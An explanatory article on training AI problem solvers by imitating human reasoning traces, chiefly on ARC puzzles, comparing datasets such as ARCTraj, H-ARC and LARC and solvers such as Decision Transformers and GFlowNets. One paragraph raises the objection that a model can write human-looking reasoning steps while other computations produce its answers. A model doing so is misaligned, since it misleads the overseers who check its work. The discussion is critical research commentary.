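# Imitating human reasoning traces to train AI problem solvers

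## What a reasoning trace is and how a solver learns from one

A reasoning trace is a record of the steps between a problem and its answer, in words, actions or code. People leave traces when they solve puzzles, write programs or prove theorems. Engineers can use these traces to build a solver, meaning any AI system that solves problems. They can train a model to imitate the recorded steps or use the steps to guide a search for the solution. The practice grew out of psychology. In the late 1950s, researchers began to write programs whose steps they could compare with what people said aloud while working on the same problems.

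A small made-up puzzle shows how much the kind of record matters. It follows the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new input. Digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, stores its puzzles the same way.

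```
first demonstration      second demonstration     test
2 0 0  ->  2 0 0         0 0 3  ->  0 0 3         0 4 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      2 0 0         0 0 0      0 0 3         0 0 0
0 0 0      2 0 0         0 0 0      0 0 3         0 0 0
```

Real ARC puzzles are mostly larger and harder. François Chollet, who proposed the corpus in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), tried to make them require only "Core Knowledge", such as a grasp of objects, number and simple geometry. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. The same report puts the median number of demonstration pairs at three. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with two attempts per puzzle and no partial credit. ARC-AGI-1, the original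 1,000 puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, share this format, but the newer puzzles require more steps in sequence. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with interactive games whose goals the player must discover.

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next. If imitating human traces helps on ARC, something about how people solve the puzzles must carry over from one to another.

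### Four records of one solution

Suppose a person solves the puzzle on a screen that logs each click. The log reads: set row 2, column 2 to 4; set row 3, column 2 to 4; submit. It records every move in order, including any the person later undid, but it does not record the rule the person followed. "Extend the colour downwards" and "fill the whole column" both produce these clicks, and they would produce different ones only if the coloured cell were lower in the grid. The time the person spent studying the demonstrations may show up only as a pause before the first click, if it shows up at all.

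A think-aloud report is a recording of what a person says while solving a problem. One might run: "Two in the corner, goes down the left side. Three, right side. So it fills the side... no, mine's in the middle. Oh, it just drops. Down, down, done." The report includes a hypothesis that the solver never tried on screen, that the rule is to paint the nearer side of the grid. This fits both demonstrations and fails only on the test input. But the wording is imprecise. Taken literally, "it just drops" would move the coloured cell and leave the top row empty.

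Asked afterwards to write up the solution, the same person might produce: "Each input has one coloured cell in its top row. The output repeats that colour in every cell below it. The test cell is in the middle column, so the whole middle column becomes 4." This version states the rule clearly and derives the answer from it, but it leaves out the false start and follows the order of the argument rather than the order of discovery. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, argue that explaining one's thinking to someone else also alters the sequence of thoughts, because people lean towards orderly strategies that are easy to communicate. By contrast, a person who only thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 says fragments such as "carry the 2" and "let's see".

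A short program is the fourth kind of record:

```
def solve(grid):
    for c in range(len(grid[0])):
        if grid[0][c] != 0:
            for r in range(1, len(grid)):
                grid[r][c] = grid[0][c]
    return grid
```

Anyone can check this by running it on the two demonstrations. It doesn't show how the person found the rule, and it also determines the output in cases the person never considered. For example, if the top row has two coloured cells, it fills both columns.

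How much a record of actions leaves open about the reasoning behind them is partly an empirical question. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used data from 72 people who talked aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, once from the choices alone and once with the transcripts added. With the transcripts, the programs fitted held-out choices significantly better on average, though only 59.7% of the people showed the improvement. For 69.4% of them, the best program also changed family, for example from one that directly compares the values of two gambles to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each. The change of family is a less firm result than the better prediction, because the language model's proposals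 vary from run to run and the study does not report how often two searches from choices alone would end in different families.

### Spoken protocols and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, built the General Problem Solver partly as a theory of how people think. The program compared its current position with the goal, chose a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation did not yet apply, the program set a subgoal of making it applicable. Newell and Simon's method was to write a program that worked on problems people find hard, without using abilities people lack, such as very rapid arithmetic. They then gathered protocols, which are detailed transcripts of what people said while working on the same problems, and revised the program where it differed from what people did.

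So researchers were already using human traces to correct a machine's steps, but they made every correction by hand. Reading the transcripts was also slow. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate the reading with PAS-I, a program that inferred from a person's speech how their state of knowledge changed as they worked on a problem.

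Whether a researcher can trust such a transcript depends on how the experimenter asked for it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, start from the assumption that people can report only what passes through short-term memory, the small store of whatever they are attending to at the moment. It follows that people should speak during the task, because afterwards they have to reconstruct what they thought, and that the experimenter should ask for nothing they would not have attended to anyway. Ericsson and Simon sort reports by the work that comes between thought and speech:

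- At Level 1 the thought is already in words, and saying it changes nothing.
- At Level 2 the person has to put an image or other non-verbal content into words, which may slow the work but leaves its course alone.
- At Level 3 the person has to select, infer or give reasons, and the thinking itself may change.

The experiments they review mostly support this. Karpf compared 40 people who thought aloud while solving discrimination problems with 20 who stayed silent. Those who thought aloud solved a similar number but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith had people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks and pegs, and those people then did much better on a harder version. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies found that plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), while asking people to describe or explain their thinking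 improved performance. Explanations collected as training data may therefore come from better reasoning than people would otherwise have done, but for the same reason they are a poorer record of how people ordinarily reason.

Even a reliable report of someone's reasoning leaves steps out. When people recognise a pattern or recall a familiar fact, only the result reaches short-term memory, and the same becomes true of many skills after long practice. People also tend to stop talking when the mental load is heaviest. These gaps probably matter a good deal on ARC, because a person may see a symmetry at a glance and be unable to explain how they saw it.

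Language models have made large collections of reasoning traces practical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A speech-to-text model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Coding the 4,947 usable trials by hand would have taken 816 hours; the language model took less than two and cost $74. It agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other. Nearly a fifth of the original 6,400 trials contained nothing relevant to the task. Players who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while a silent control group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance.

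### States, actions and the behaviour-cloning loss

The graphs in that study contain states and actions, which any method of imitation needs. A state is the situation at one moment (in the Game of 24, the numbers still available). An action, such as adding two of the numbers, takes the player from one state to the next. A trajectory is a trace recorded as an ordered list of states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on). In the grid puzzle, each state consists of the demonstrations, the test input and the current answer grid, and the click log supplies three actions.

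Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each state. The model assigns a probability p to every possible action, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

which is the sum, over all steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability near 0 adds a great deal. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the three-step log works out as follows.

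| Recorded action | Probability from the model | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| set row 2, column 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| set row 3, column 2 to 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| submit | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| whole trajectory | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.36, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product, 1.02. Reducing the loss is therefore the same as making the whole recorded sequence of actions more probable. If training raises the first probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.55.

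If the model had put most of the remaining 0.5 on painting the bottom cell first, that order would produce the same finished grid, but the loss would still count it as a mismatch. The loss also doesn't measure whether an action was good, so a slip of the mouse counts as much as a sound move unless someone removes it from the data.

Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example texts, uses the same loss. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the problem plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss becomes − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where x is the problem and yᵢ is the i-th token of the recorded solution. If the click log is written out as text, the two sums are equal, because the probability of "set row 2, column 2 to 4" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token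 losses add up to the same 0.69.

In the written explanation above, the decision depends on a few words such as "below" and "middle". Most of the tokens are ordinary grammar, but the standard loss weights every token equally. A model can therefore lower its loss a fair amount by learning how such explanations sound.

### Methods that do without human steps

In distillation, a model trains with the same loss, but the traces or outputs it learns from come from another model, the teacher, rather than from people. In his textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the core step in making a reasoning model is usually either distillation or large-scale reinforcement learning. The teacher has typically been through a good deal of reinforcement learning itself. Lambert cites OpenThoughts, a public set of 1.2 million examples distilled from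 a model called QwQ-32B, which is more solutions than any group of human volunteers is likely to write out.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts. It produces several answers to a problem, a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The checker compares two numbers for a sum and runs tests for a program. If a model got three of eight attempts at the grid puzzle right, training would favour everything it wrote in those three, including any faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right grid. In its simplest form, the method is behaviour cloning with the model's own successes as the demonstrations. Lambert notes that fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, whereas this method may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. He credits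 OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with its first successful use.

Program synthesis looks for a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the winners of an early ARC contest on the competition site Kaggle used this method, searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations for one that reproduced every demonstration. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations. A hundred operations allow a million three-step programs and a hundred million four-step ones, so the order in which the search tries them matters a great deal. Fitting the demonstrations also doesn't prove that a program has the right rule. In the puzzle above, for example, a program that paints the nearer side of the grid passes both demonstrations.

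Test-time training updates the model's weights after the solver receives a puzzle. The model trains on that puzzle's demonstrations, usually along with altered copies such as rotated or recoloured grids, and then predicts the test output. The training target is the output grid, so the method needs no record of anyone's reasoning steps. ARC Prize lists this kind of adaptation as one of the methods behind the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 contests.

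### What researchers disagree about

All these methods can run without human steps, so it is unclear whether human traces make better solvers. A trace contains information that a bare answer lacks, and it might spare a model a lot of blind search. But a model with a reliable checker can generate almost any number of its own steps, and it may learn more easily from those than from sentences that people wrote for other people.

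Mistakes in human traces are a separate problem. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports 1,346 think-aloud traces on problems that require no expertise, of which 507 reached a correct answer and 836 did not. A model that imitated the whole collection would mostly be imitating failed attempts. Keeping only the traces with correct answers removes these attempts, but it also discards the good reasoning in some of them and leaves bad steps in traces that happened to reach the right answer. How much models pick up the errors in their training traces is an empirical question.

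The remaining dispute is about whether training a system to reason like a human makes it safer. If a system works in steps that people recognise, they may find it easier to check its work and predict where it will go wrong. On this view, likeness to human reasoning is a reasonable alignment target, meaning a property that a system is trained to have so that it behaves as people intend. One objection is that a model can learn to write human-looking steps while different computations produce its answers. Another is that people who reason in ordinary human ways also take shortcuts and deceive one another.

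## The case for training on recorded human steps

An ARC puzzle shows what the output should look like but not how to produce it. Researchers who favour human traces think this gap explains much of the trouble machines have had with ARC. *ARCTraj* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument at greatest length. It argues that program synthesis has little to guide its search, that language models propose better candidates but face the same enormous space of programs, and that test-time training still learns from finished grids. A recorded human solution would supply the missing steps, because it shows which part of the grid a person worked on, what they did to it and in what order.

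The argument depends on two claims that need separate evidence: that a solver learns better from intermediate steps than from answers alone, and that the steps should come from people. Once someone knows a puzzle's rule, they can write a short script to generate solution steps. If a solver learns equally well from those, recording people adds expense without improving the solver. Park, Im and colleagues (2023) give a reason to prefer human steps in *Unraveling the ARC Puzzle*. They hypothesise that modelling human thinking will narrow the gap between machine-learning models and human intelligence, since people solve new ARC puzzles readily and the models of the time did not.

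### What ARCTraj records

All the solvers in this section come from one research group at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea. The group's human data come from O2ARC (Object-Oriented ARC), a website that logs people's actions as they solve puzzles. The demonstrations appear on the left, the test input in the centre and an editable grid on the right, beside a palette of ten colours. O2ARC also lets people select a whole shape and move, rotate, flip or copy it, while Chollet's original testing page offered little more than colouring.

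ARCTraj is a dataset of these logs. It stores each action as a triplet of category, object and operation, together with the grid and the time. The category is selection, colouring, object manipulation, clipboard, history (undo and redo) or "critical", which covers resizing and submitting. The object is the region the person selected, and the operation is what they did to it. In the small puzzle from the previous section, a coloured cell in the top row extends to the bottom of its column. Someone who starts from a copy of the test input might leave this record:

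| Category | Object | Operation | Reward after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | the two cells below the 4 | SelectGrid | 0 |
| Colouring | the same two cells | Paint | 1 |
| Critical | the finished grid | Submit | 1 |

The reward is 1 whenever the current grid equals the correct output and 0 otherwise, so here it reaches 1 before the person submits.

This record holds more than the plain click log did. A person who thinks "extend the colour downwards" would probably select the two empty cells, while one who thinks "fill the whole column" might select all three. Like the click log, the record leaves out ideas that the person never tried on screen. (LARC, an earlier collection, has explanations in plain language but no actions.)

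ARCTraj covers the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Kim, Choi and colleagues report 10,672 trajectories in one table and 10,193 valid ones in another, and their average of 25.5 per task fits the lower figure. They also report about 100 participants in one place and more than 300 in another. Each task drew 13.9 people on average, so 100 participants would have attempted about 56 tasks each, and 300 about 19. The number of participants matters to anyone who treats the trajectories as a sample of how people reason, because in the smaller group the habits of a few prolific users could skew the whole dataset.

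### The comparison with H-ARC

H-ARC, a dataset by LeGris and colleagues, also records people solving ARC puzzles step by step. It includes the harder evaluation tasks, which ARCTraj lacks. Most of its entries are edits to single pixels (cells of the grid). On the 400 tasks that the two datasets share, Kim, Choi and colleagues report these figures:

| | ARCTraj | H-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 10,672 | 7,916 |
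| Participants | about 100, or over 300 | 783 |
| Recorded actions | 208,721 | 241,697 |
| Share of object-related actions | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of grids that appear in more than one trajectory | 43.7% | 11.4% |

In the 15.2% figure, every selection counts as a separate action. H-ARC does not record selections separately, and ARCTraj's share rises to 37.7% when they are left out. Counted this way, a solution takes about 8 operations in ARCTraj and about 31 in H-ARC.

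Kim, Choi and colleagues conclude that ARCTraj captures reasoning at a higher level, but the two groups of people used different tools, which alone could produce much of the difference. People who have a rotate button will use it, and the higher share of common grids may also come from the tools. Someone who recolours a nine-cell square one cell at a time can pass through any of 510 intermediate grids, depending on the order, while someone who selects the square and paints it passes through none. People following the same plan are therefore more likely to produce matching grids in an object log than in a pixel log. H-ARC's 11.4% is also uncertain, because Kim, Choi and colleagues give its number of distinct grids as both 68,914 and 127,146. With the larger number, the share would be about 6%.

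Shorter trajectories are useful for training, whatever makes them short, because a model that imitates 8 decisions has fewer chances to go wrong than one that imitates 31.

### What the trajectories show about how people work

People mostly selected small regions, from a single cell to a 3-by-3 block. Selection sizes peak at 1, 4, 9 and 16 cells, the areas of squares. Narrow bars are also common. Kim, Choi and colleagues interpret this as a preference for local, regular shapes. But ARC puzzles contain many small, regular shapes, so people may simply have been selecting the shapes in the puzzles.

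The finding about colour concerns the tasks more than the people solving them. In 266 of the 400 tasks, every colour in the correct output already appears in the test input. The other 134 also need colours from the demonstration outputs, and no task needs a colour that appears only in the demonstration inputs. Kim, Choi and colleagues infer from the colours people used that they keep track of colours across grids, but ARCTraj does not record where a person took a colour from. A solver could use this pattern in the tasks without any human data. If the permitted sources contain four of the ten colours, there are 256 ways to paint four cells instead of 10,000.

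People also converged on the same intermediate grids, even when they took different routes. To compare two trajectories, Kim, Choi and colleagues reduce each to its set of pairs, where a pair is a selected region and the operation that followed. The similarity of trajectories a and b is then

Sim(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

or the number of pairs they share divided by the number of distinct pairs in both. Two solutions with three pairs each, two of them in common, score 2/4 = 0.5. A pair that recurs across people counts as a "shared intention". In most tasks only a small share of the trajectories are unique. People also acted quickly once they had selected something: 63.7% of operations followed a single selection, and over 90% followed at most four. The word "intention" goes further than the data, however, because two people can make the same move for different reasons.

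Kim, Choi and colleagues want solvers to take these regularities as an extra input. They describe a solver as choosing the most probable output grid,

ŷ = argmax P(y | D, x, A)

where D stands for the demonstrations, x for the test input and A for auxiliary knowledge from human trajectories. A new puzzle arrives without any human trajectories. The solver would have to predict, from older puzzles, where people would look and what they would do there. Kim, Choi and colleagues leave the training of such a predictor to future work.

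### How a Decision Transformer learns from trajectories

Park and colleagues had already trained a solver on human solutions from an earlier version of O2ARC. They used a Decision Transformer, which treats a trajectory as a sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next token.

1. People solve a task in O2ARC. The researchers keep 3 to 10 different solutions and reject any that are too long, use the edit tool or return to an earlier grid.
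2. A program replays the chosen solutions on randomly generated 5-by-5 grids and saves the grid after every action. A handful of human solutions becomes 10,000 training trajectories per task.
3. For each step, the model receives the current grid, the action (one of 14, such as a rotation or a flip) and a number called the return-to-go. In the original Decision Transformer this number is the reward still to come. Park and colleagues let it rise in equal steps from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so in a trajectory of four grids it takes the values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.
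4. The model predicts the next grid, action and return-to-go, and training reduces the sum of the three errors.
5. At test time the model receives only a starting grid. It feeds each prediction back in as its next input until it produces an "end" action or runs out of steps.

The loss in step 4 is

L = Σᵢ [ CE(sᵢ, ŝᵢ) + CE(aᵢ, âᵢ) + (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² ]

where s is the grid, a the action, r the return-to-go, and a hat marks a prediction. CE, the cross-entropy, is the same negative logarithm as in the behaviour-cloning loss. The middle term is that loss, and the other two terms train the model to predict the grid and its own progress.

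This design makes the model draw the result of every action itself, even though a program could carry out the action exactly. Park and colleagues found that the model often chose the right action but then drew the wrong grid, so they added a map of the objects in the grid as a fourth input. A hand-written algorithm makes the map by pulling neighbouring cells together if they share a colour, pushing them apart if they do not, and grouping the cells that end up close. On 128 ARC tasks that involve objects, the algorithm found 88% of the objects.

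The table gives the percentage of test grids that each version solved. The behaviour-cloning rows use the same model without the return-to-go.

| Model | Diagonal flip | Tetris | Gravity | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 80.9 | 50.0 | 64.4 |
| Behaviour cloning with object map | 72.4 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 79.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.5 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 70.0 |
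| Decision Transformer with object map | 90.0 | 83.8 | 59.0 | 86.4 |

The top row is weaker support for recorded steps than it appears. A similar network without them solved nothing, but a diagonal flip only moves each of 25 cells to a fixed new place, and 10,000 pairs of inputs and outputs ought to teach a network that. The zero score suggests a weak baseline more than a rule that a model can learn only from steps. The return-to-go helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which makes sense because every training trajectory ended in success and the number indicated only how far along it was. The object map added 12 to 16 points to the Decision Transformer on every task, but that knowledge came from the researchers' own study of the puzzles, not from the traces.

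The models also did not have to discover a rule, which is the main difficulty of ARC. Three of the tasks come from Mini-ARC, a set of 5-by-5 puzzles, and one from ARC. Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and tested it on 2,000 new grids of that task, without showing it the demonstrations. They say they made the test grids in the same way as the training grids. If so, a script that replayed one of the human solutions should get every test grid right. The results show that a network can learn from traces to carry out a short, fixed procedure, but not that it can find the procedure for a new puzzle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would need a further component to recognise which task it had been given.

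### Reinforcement learning with O2ARC's actions

Human trajectories should be especially useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent (the model that tries out the actions) struggles to find its first reward. *ARCLE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents an environment in which agents edit ARC grids with 35 operations modelled on O2ARC's. Each action combines an operation with a selected region. A 5-by-5 grid allows 2²⁵ selections, about 34 million. If the agent may select only rectangles, there are 225 selections and, with ten colours, 2,250 possible painting actions. If a puzzle needs three particular painting actions in order, choosing painting actions at random would produce them about once in 11 billion attempts. ARCLE's basic reward is 1 for submitting exactly the right grid and 0 for anything else, so an agent could practise for a very long time and learn nothing.

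A human trajectory would lead the agent straight to a rewarded grid. Kim, Choi and colleagues write that ARCLE uses ARCTraj this way, first cloning people's actions and then improving on them by reinforcement learning. In the experiments that Lee, Kim and colleagues published, however, people supplied the agent's tools but no example steps. The agent learned from its own attempts, using a common algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It could only paint rectangles, on grids of at most 5 by 5, and it could see the answer grid throughout, so it was learning to copy a picture efficiently. The researchers also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that counted wrong cells. Even so, standard PPO learned nothing when the starting grid and the goal were random. When Lee, Kim and colleagues also trained the agent to predict its rewards and the next grid, three of four runs passed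 95%.

In *Enhancing Analogical Reasoning in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Model-Based RL*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024) also trained their agents on self-generated experience. They compared PPO with DreamerV3, which learns a model of how actions change the grid and trains on sequences simulated with that model. They chose four ARC training tasks that an agent can solve by rotating and flipping the whole grid, and limited the agents to those operations and submitting an answer. For each task, they generated 1,000 training examples and tested the agent on 100 new inputs.

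DreamerV3 reached 100% when the task was to flip a 3-by-3 grid along its diagonal, and about 40% when the size of the grid varied. PPO stayed near 20% on both. DreamerV3's 40% is little better than chance. Rotations and flips can put a square grid into only eight arrangements, and the agent had three submissions, so three different random guesses would succeed about 38% of the time.

Lee, Sim and colleagues also tested transfer between two versions of one rule, training the agent on the second version before testing it. An agent that had mastered the flip on 3-by-3 grids approached 100% on grids of varied sizes after this further training. In the opposite order, the earlier training on varied sizes reduced the agent's score to about 40% on the 3-by-3 grids, which it had learned perfectly without that training.

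### Diffusion and GFlowNet solvers

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed collection of trajectories, with no further attempts at the task, so it can use recordings directly. *Diffusion-Based Offline RL for Improved Decision-Making in Augmented ARC Task* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines three networks. The first compresses a sequence of five actions into a short code. The second, a diffusion model, proposes codes that suit the current grid by turning random noise into plausible samples in many small steps. The third, the Q-function, estimates how much reward each proposal will bring. The agent takes one action from the proposal with the highest estimate, then repeats the process.

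Kim, Choi and colleagues describe these codes as the product of real human strategies. In the 2024 paper, however, a script generated every trajectory. Kim, Park and colleagues judged that ARC offered too few trajectories to train on, so they programmed a generator for a single task, in which the solver doubles the height of the grid, copies the pattern into the lower half and flips the upper half. It produced 5,000 episodes. One in ten followed the correct steps and submitted the answer, and the rest departed from those steps at a random point.

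The test used 100 new examples of the same task. Without the Q-function, the method is close to behaviour cloning. It reached the correct grid in about 37% of cases and submitted it in about 10%, roughly the share of training episodes that ended well. With the Q-function, it reached the correct grid in over 90% of cases and submitted it in about 77%. It also learned to skip the flip on grids where flipping changes nothing, although no training episode had done so. When most recorded attempts are bad, plain imitation tends to reproduce the failures, but a reward signal can pick out the useful steps. This may also apply to human recordings, since they contain failed attempts too, but this experiment used no human data.

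A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to generate new solutions, sampling each with a probability proportional to its reward, so a solution with twice the reward should turn up twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one good solution. In *Solution Augmentation for ARC Problems Using GFlowNet*, Hwang et al. (2025) used a GFlowNet to generate over 100,000 trajectories per task in less than an hour. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on these trajectories and report a 28.6% improvement in its accuracy on ARC tasks.

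This is better evidence for the value of intermediate steps than anything in the Decision Transformer experiment, because a general-purpose model improved after training on them. It gives little support to the claim that the steps should come from people. Kim, Choi and colleagues write that ARCTraj's human trajectories guided the GFlowNet towards good solutions, whereas Hwang et al. present their method's independence from outside demonstrations as an advantage. People did influence the method indirectly, as Hwang describes analysing human solutions to design the reward in a Korean thesis on the same approach.

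### What the success rates measure

Kim, Choi and colleagues list these solvers together in a summary of what researchers have built with trajectories. The solvers' success rates are not directly comparable because they had to do different things.

| Solver | Range in the ARCTraj summary | Task in the original experiment | Source of the training trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Lee, Kim and colleagues) | 55–70% | reproduce a visible answer on grids up to 5 by 5 | the agent's own attempts |
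| DreamerV3 (Lee, Sim and colleagues) | 38–100% | four tasks, new inputs to tasks it had trained on | the agent's own attempts |
| Decision Transformer (Park and colleagues) | 59–90% | four tasks, one model each, new grids of the same task | a few human solutions, replayed on random grids |
| Diffusion (Kim, Park and colleagues) | 77–92% | one task, new examples of it | a script |

The 59–90% range covers scores from 59% on the gravity task to 90% on the diagonal flip, both with the object map. The diffusion solver's 77–92% range combines two measures, submitting the right grid and merely reaching it. These ranges cannot show which method is better, and none of them measures success on a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule. Only the Decision Transformer learned from human steps. Kim, Choi and colleagues write that none of the solvers reaches human-level reasoning on unseen ARC tasks.

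They attribute this partly to how researchers have used trajectories. They think existing solvers copy what people did without modelling why, and that richer cues would help. They report that intention labels, which name the subgoal behind a stretch of actions, add 6 to 8 points to a Decision Transformer, and that selection patterns make a GFlowNet's output 14% more diverse. But they do not describe the tasks or the set-up behind either figure.

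Their own procedure for preparing the data also removes some of those cues. For reinforcement learning, it drops the separate selection steps, about 60% of all logged actions, and keeps the selected object only as part of each operation. For sequence models, it drops the object too. The data would then show that two cells in a column turned into 4s, but not whether the person had selected two cells or three, which might have distinguished "extend the colour downwards" from "fill the whole column".

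None of these experiments directly tests the case for human steps. A direct test would train two identical models on the same puzzles, one with human trajectories and the other with scripted ones, and then give both models puzzles with new rules. If the model trained on human trajectories did better, people's steps would have to contain something more than a correct route to the answer.

*JaxARC* (2026) instead attributes the slow progress of reinforcement learning on ARC to slow software. Modern algorithms need billions of steps, and the ARCLE environment's design makes it too slow to supply them in a reasonable time. If this diagnosis is right, agents mainly need far more practice, and a faster environment would help them more than a larger collection of human solutions.

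## Human records in program search and test-time training

A solver can use the record of a human solution to narrow the set of answers it has to consider, without copying the solution. An intermediate grid from the person's solution can split a long search into two short ones, and a written instruction can indicate which operations are worth trying. A record used this way doesn't have to be a good demonstration in every detail, because the solver finds the steps itself and can check them against the puzzle.

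### What an intermediate grid saves

Suppose a program-synthesis solver has 20 operations and a puzzle needs six of them in sequence. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, six-step programs. If the solver is given the correct grid after step 3, called a waypoint, it can search for three steps that lead from the input to the waypoint, and then for three more that lead from the waypoint to the output. Each search covers 20³ = 8,000 programs, so the total is 16,000, which is 4,000 times fewer. ARCTraj, a dataset of logged human solutions, stores the grid after every action, so it contains many possible waypoints.

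The calculation assumes that the solver can guess the waypoint on a new puzzle, for which it has no human solution. The first guess doesn't have to be right. The 8,000 three-step programs produce at most 8,000 different grids, and one of these must be the waypoint. A model trained on human solutions could rank the grids by how likely a person would be to produce them while solving the puzzle. If the true waypoint is k-th in the ranking, the solver has to try at most 8,000 + 8,000k programs.

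| Rank of the true waypoint | Programs to try, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 88,000 |
| 100 | 808,000 |
| 4,000 | about 32 million |
| 8,000 | about 64 million |

Even a fairly poor guesser would avoid most of the attempts. But a guesser no better than chance would put the waypoint about halfway down the list, and so would need 32 million attempts on average, the same as a blind search.

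The waypoint must also be a grid that the solver's operations can reach. A person who paints a column one cell at a time creates intermediate grids that a solver with a "fill the column" operation would never produce.

Waypoints can also come from sources other than people. If every operation could run backwards, the solver could search from both ends for a grid that both searches reach, using the same 16,000 programs. Rotations and flips can run backwards, but cropping and deleting can't because they destroy information. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) describes earlier work by Shi and colleagues in which a separate network improves program synthesis by predicting the next intermediate state. That supports the assumption that a model can guess waypoints. But such a network could learn from the intermediate states produced by running any solved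 program one step at a time, so human waypoints would have to be better than those to be worth collecting.

### LARC and instructions written for people

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, tested how much of a solution people can put into words. Their dataset, LARC (the Language-complete Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), comes from a two-player game. A describer saw an ARC puzzle and wrote down what to expect in the input, how large the output should be and what to do. The describer then had to solve the test input, and the researchers discarded the description if the describer failed. A builder saw only the description and the test input, without the demonstrations, and had to draw the output.

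For 354 of the 400 training puzzles (88%), at least one description enabled another person to draw the right grid. This figure is a best case because describers could read earlier successful descriptions of the same puzzle, and the collection procedure kept sending people to puzzles whose best description was still in doubt. On average, builders drew the correct grid about half the time. LARC also recorded the builders' drawing actions, but these show people following instructions rather than working out a rule.

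In a sample of 532 phrases from the descriptions, direct commands, remarks that set the scene and checks on the result were about equally common. One check was "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other." A human builder can use this to notice a misunderstanding, but a system that translates each sentence into an operation can't translate it, because no operation corresponds to it.

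To see whether a machine could use the text, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues wrote 103 grid operations by hand. These operations can form about 11.6 billion five-step programs, but only 100,000 would remain if a description could reveal which ten operations matter. To get part of this reduction, their solver used a network to estimate from the description which operations were likely and which tended to go together. The solver then spent 12 minutes trying programs in order of probability and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations.

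| What the solver received | Puzzles solved, of 183 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 18 |
| Demonstrations and descriptions | 16 |
| Demonstrations and descriptions, after training on artificial descriptions | 22 |
| Descriptions alone | 0 or 1 |

The artificial descriptions came from short comments that the researchers attached to the operations, such as "fill with the color". They could describe any number of random programs by stringing these comments together, and the network could learn which words go with which operations. The human text did not help without that training. The gain from 18 to 22 is uncertain, since each version ran only once.

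The bottom row is the most informative, because builders working from the same kind of text succeeded about half the time. The text must have contained enough information for a person, so much of the failure lay in the solver. GPT-4, a larger language model, did better in a preliminary trial, solving 109 of the 354 puzzles across prompts with demonstrations, descriptions or both. It did best with both. But a description already contains the rule, so GPT-4 only had to apply it. A new ARC puzzle comes with neither a description nor a waypoint.

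### Operation sets written by hand

A program avoids the problem of translation because a computer can run it. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) builds on a set of grid operations that the researcher Michael Hodel released in 2023, together with solutions to all 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. An operation set contains human knowledge in a general form because its author decides what kinds of step ARC solutions consist of, and every search that uses the set builds its programs from those steps.

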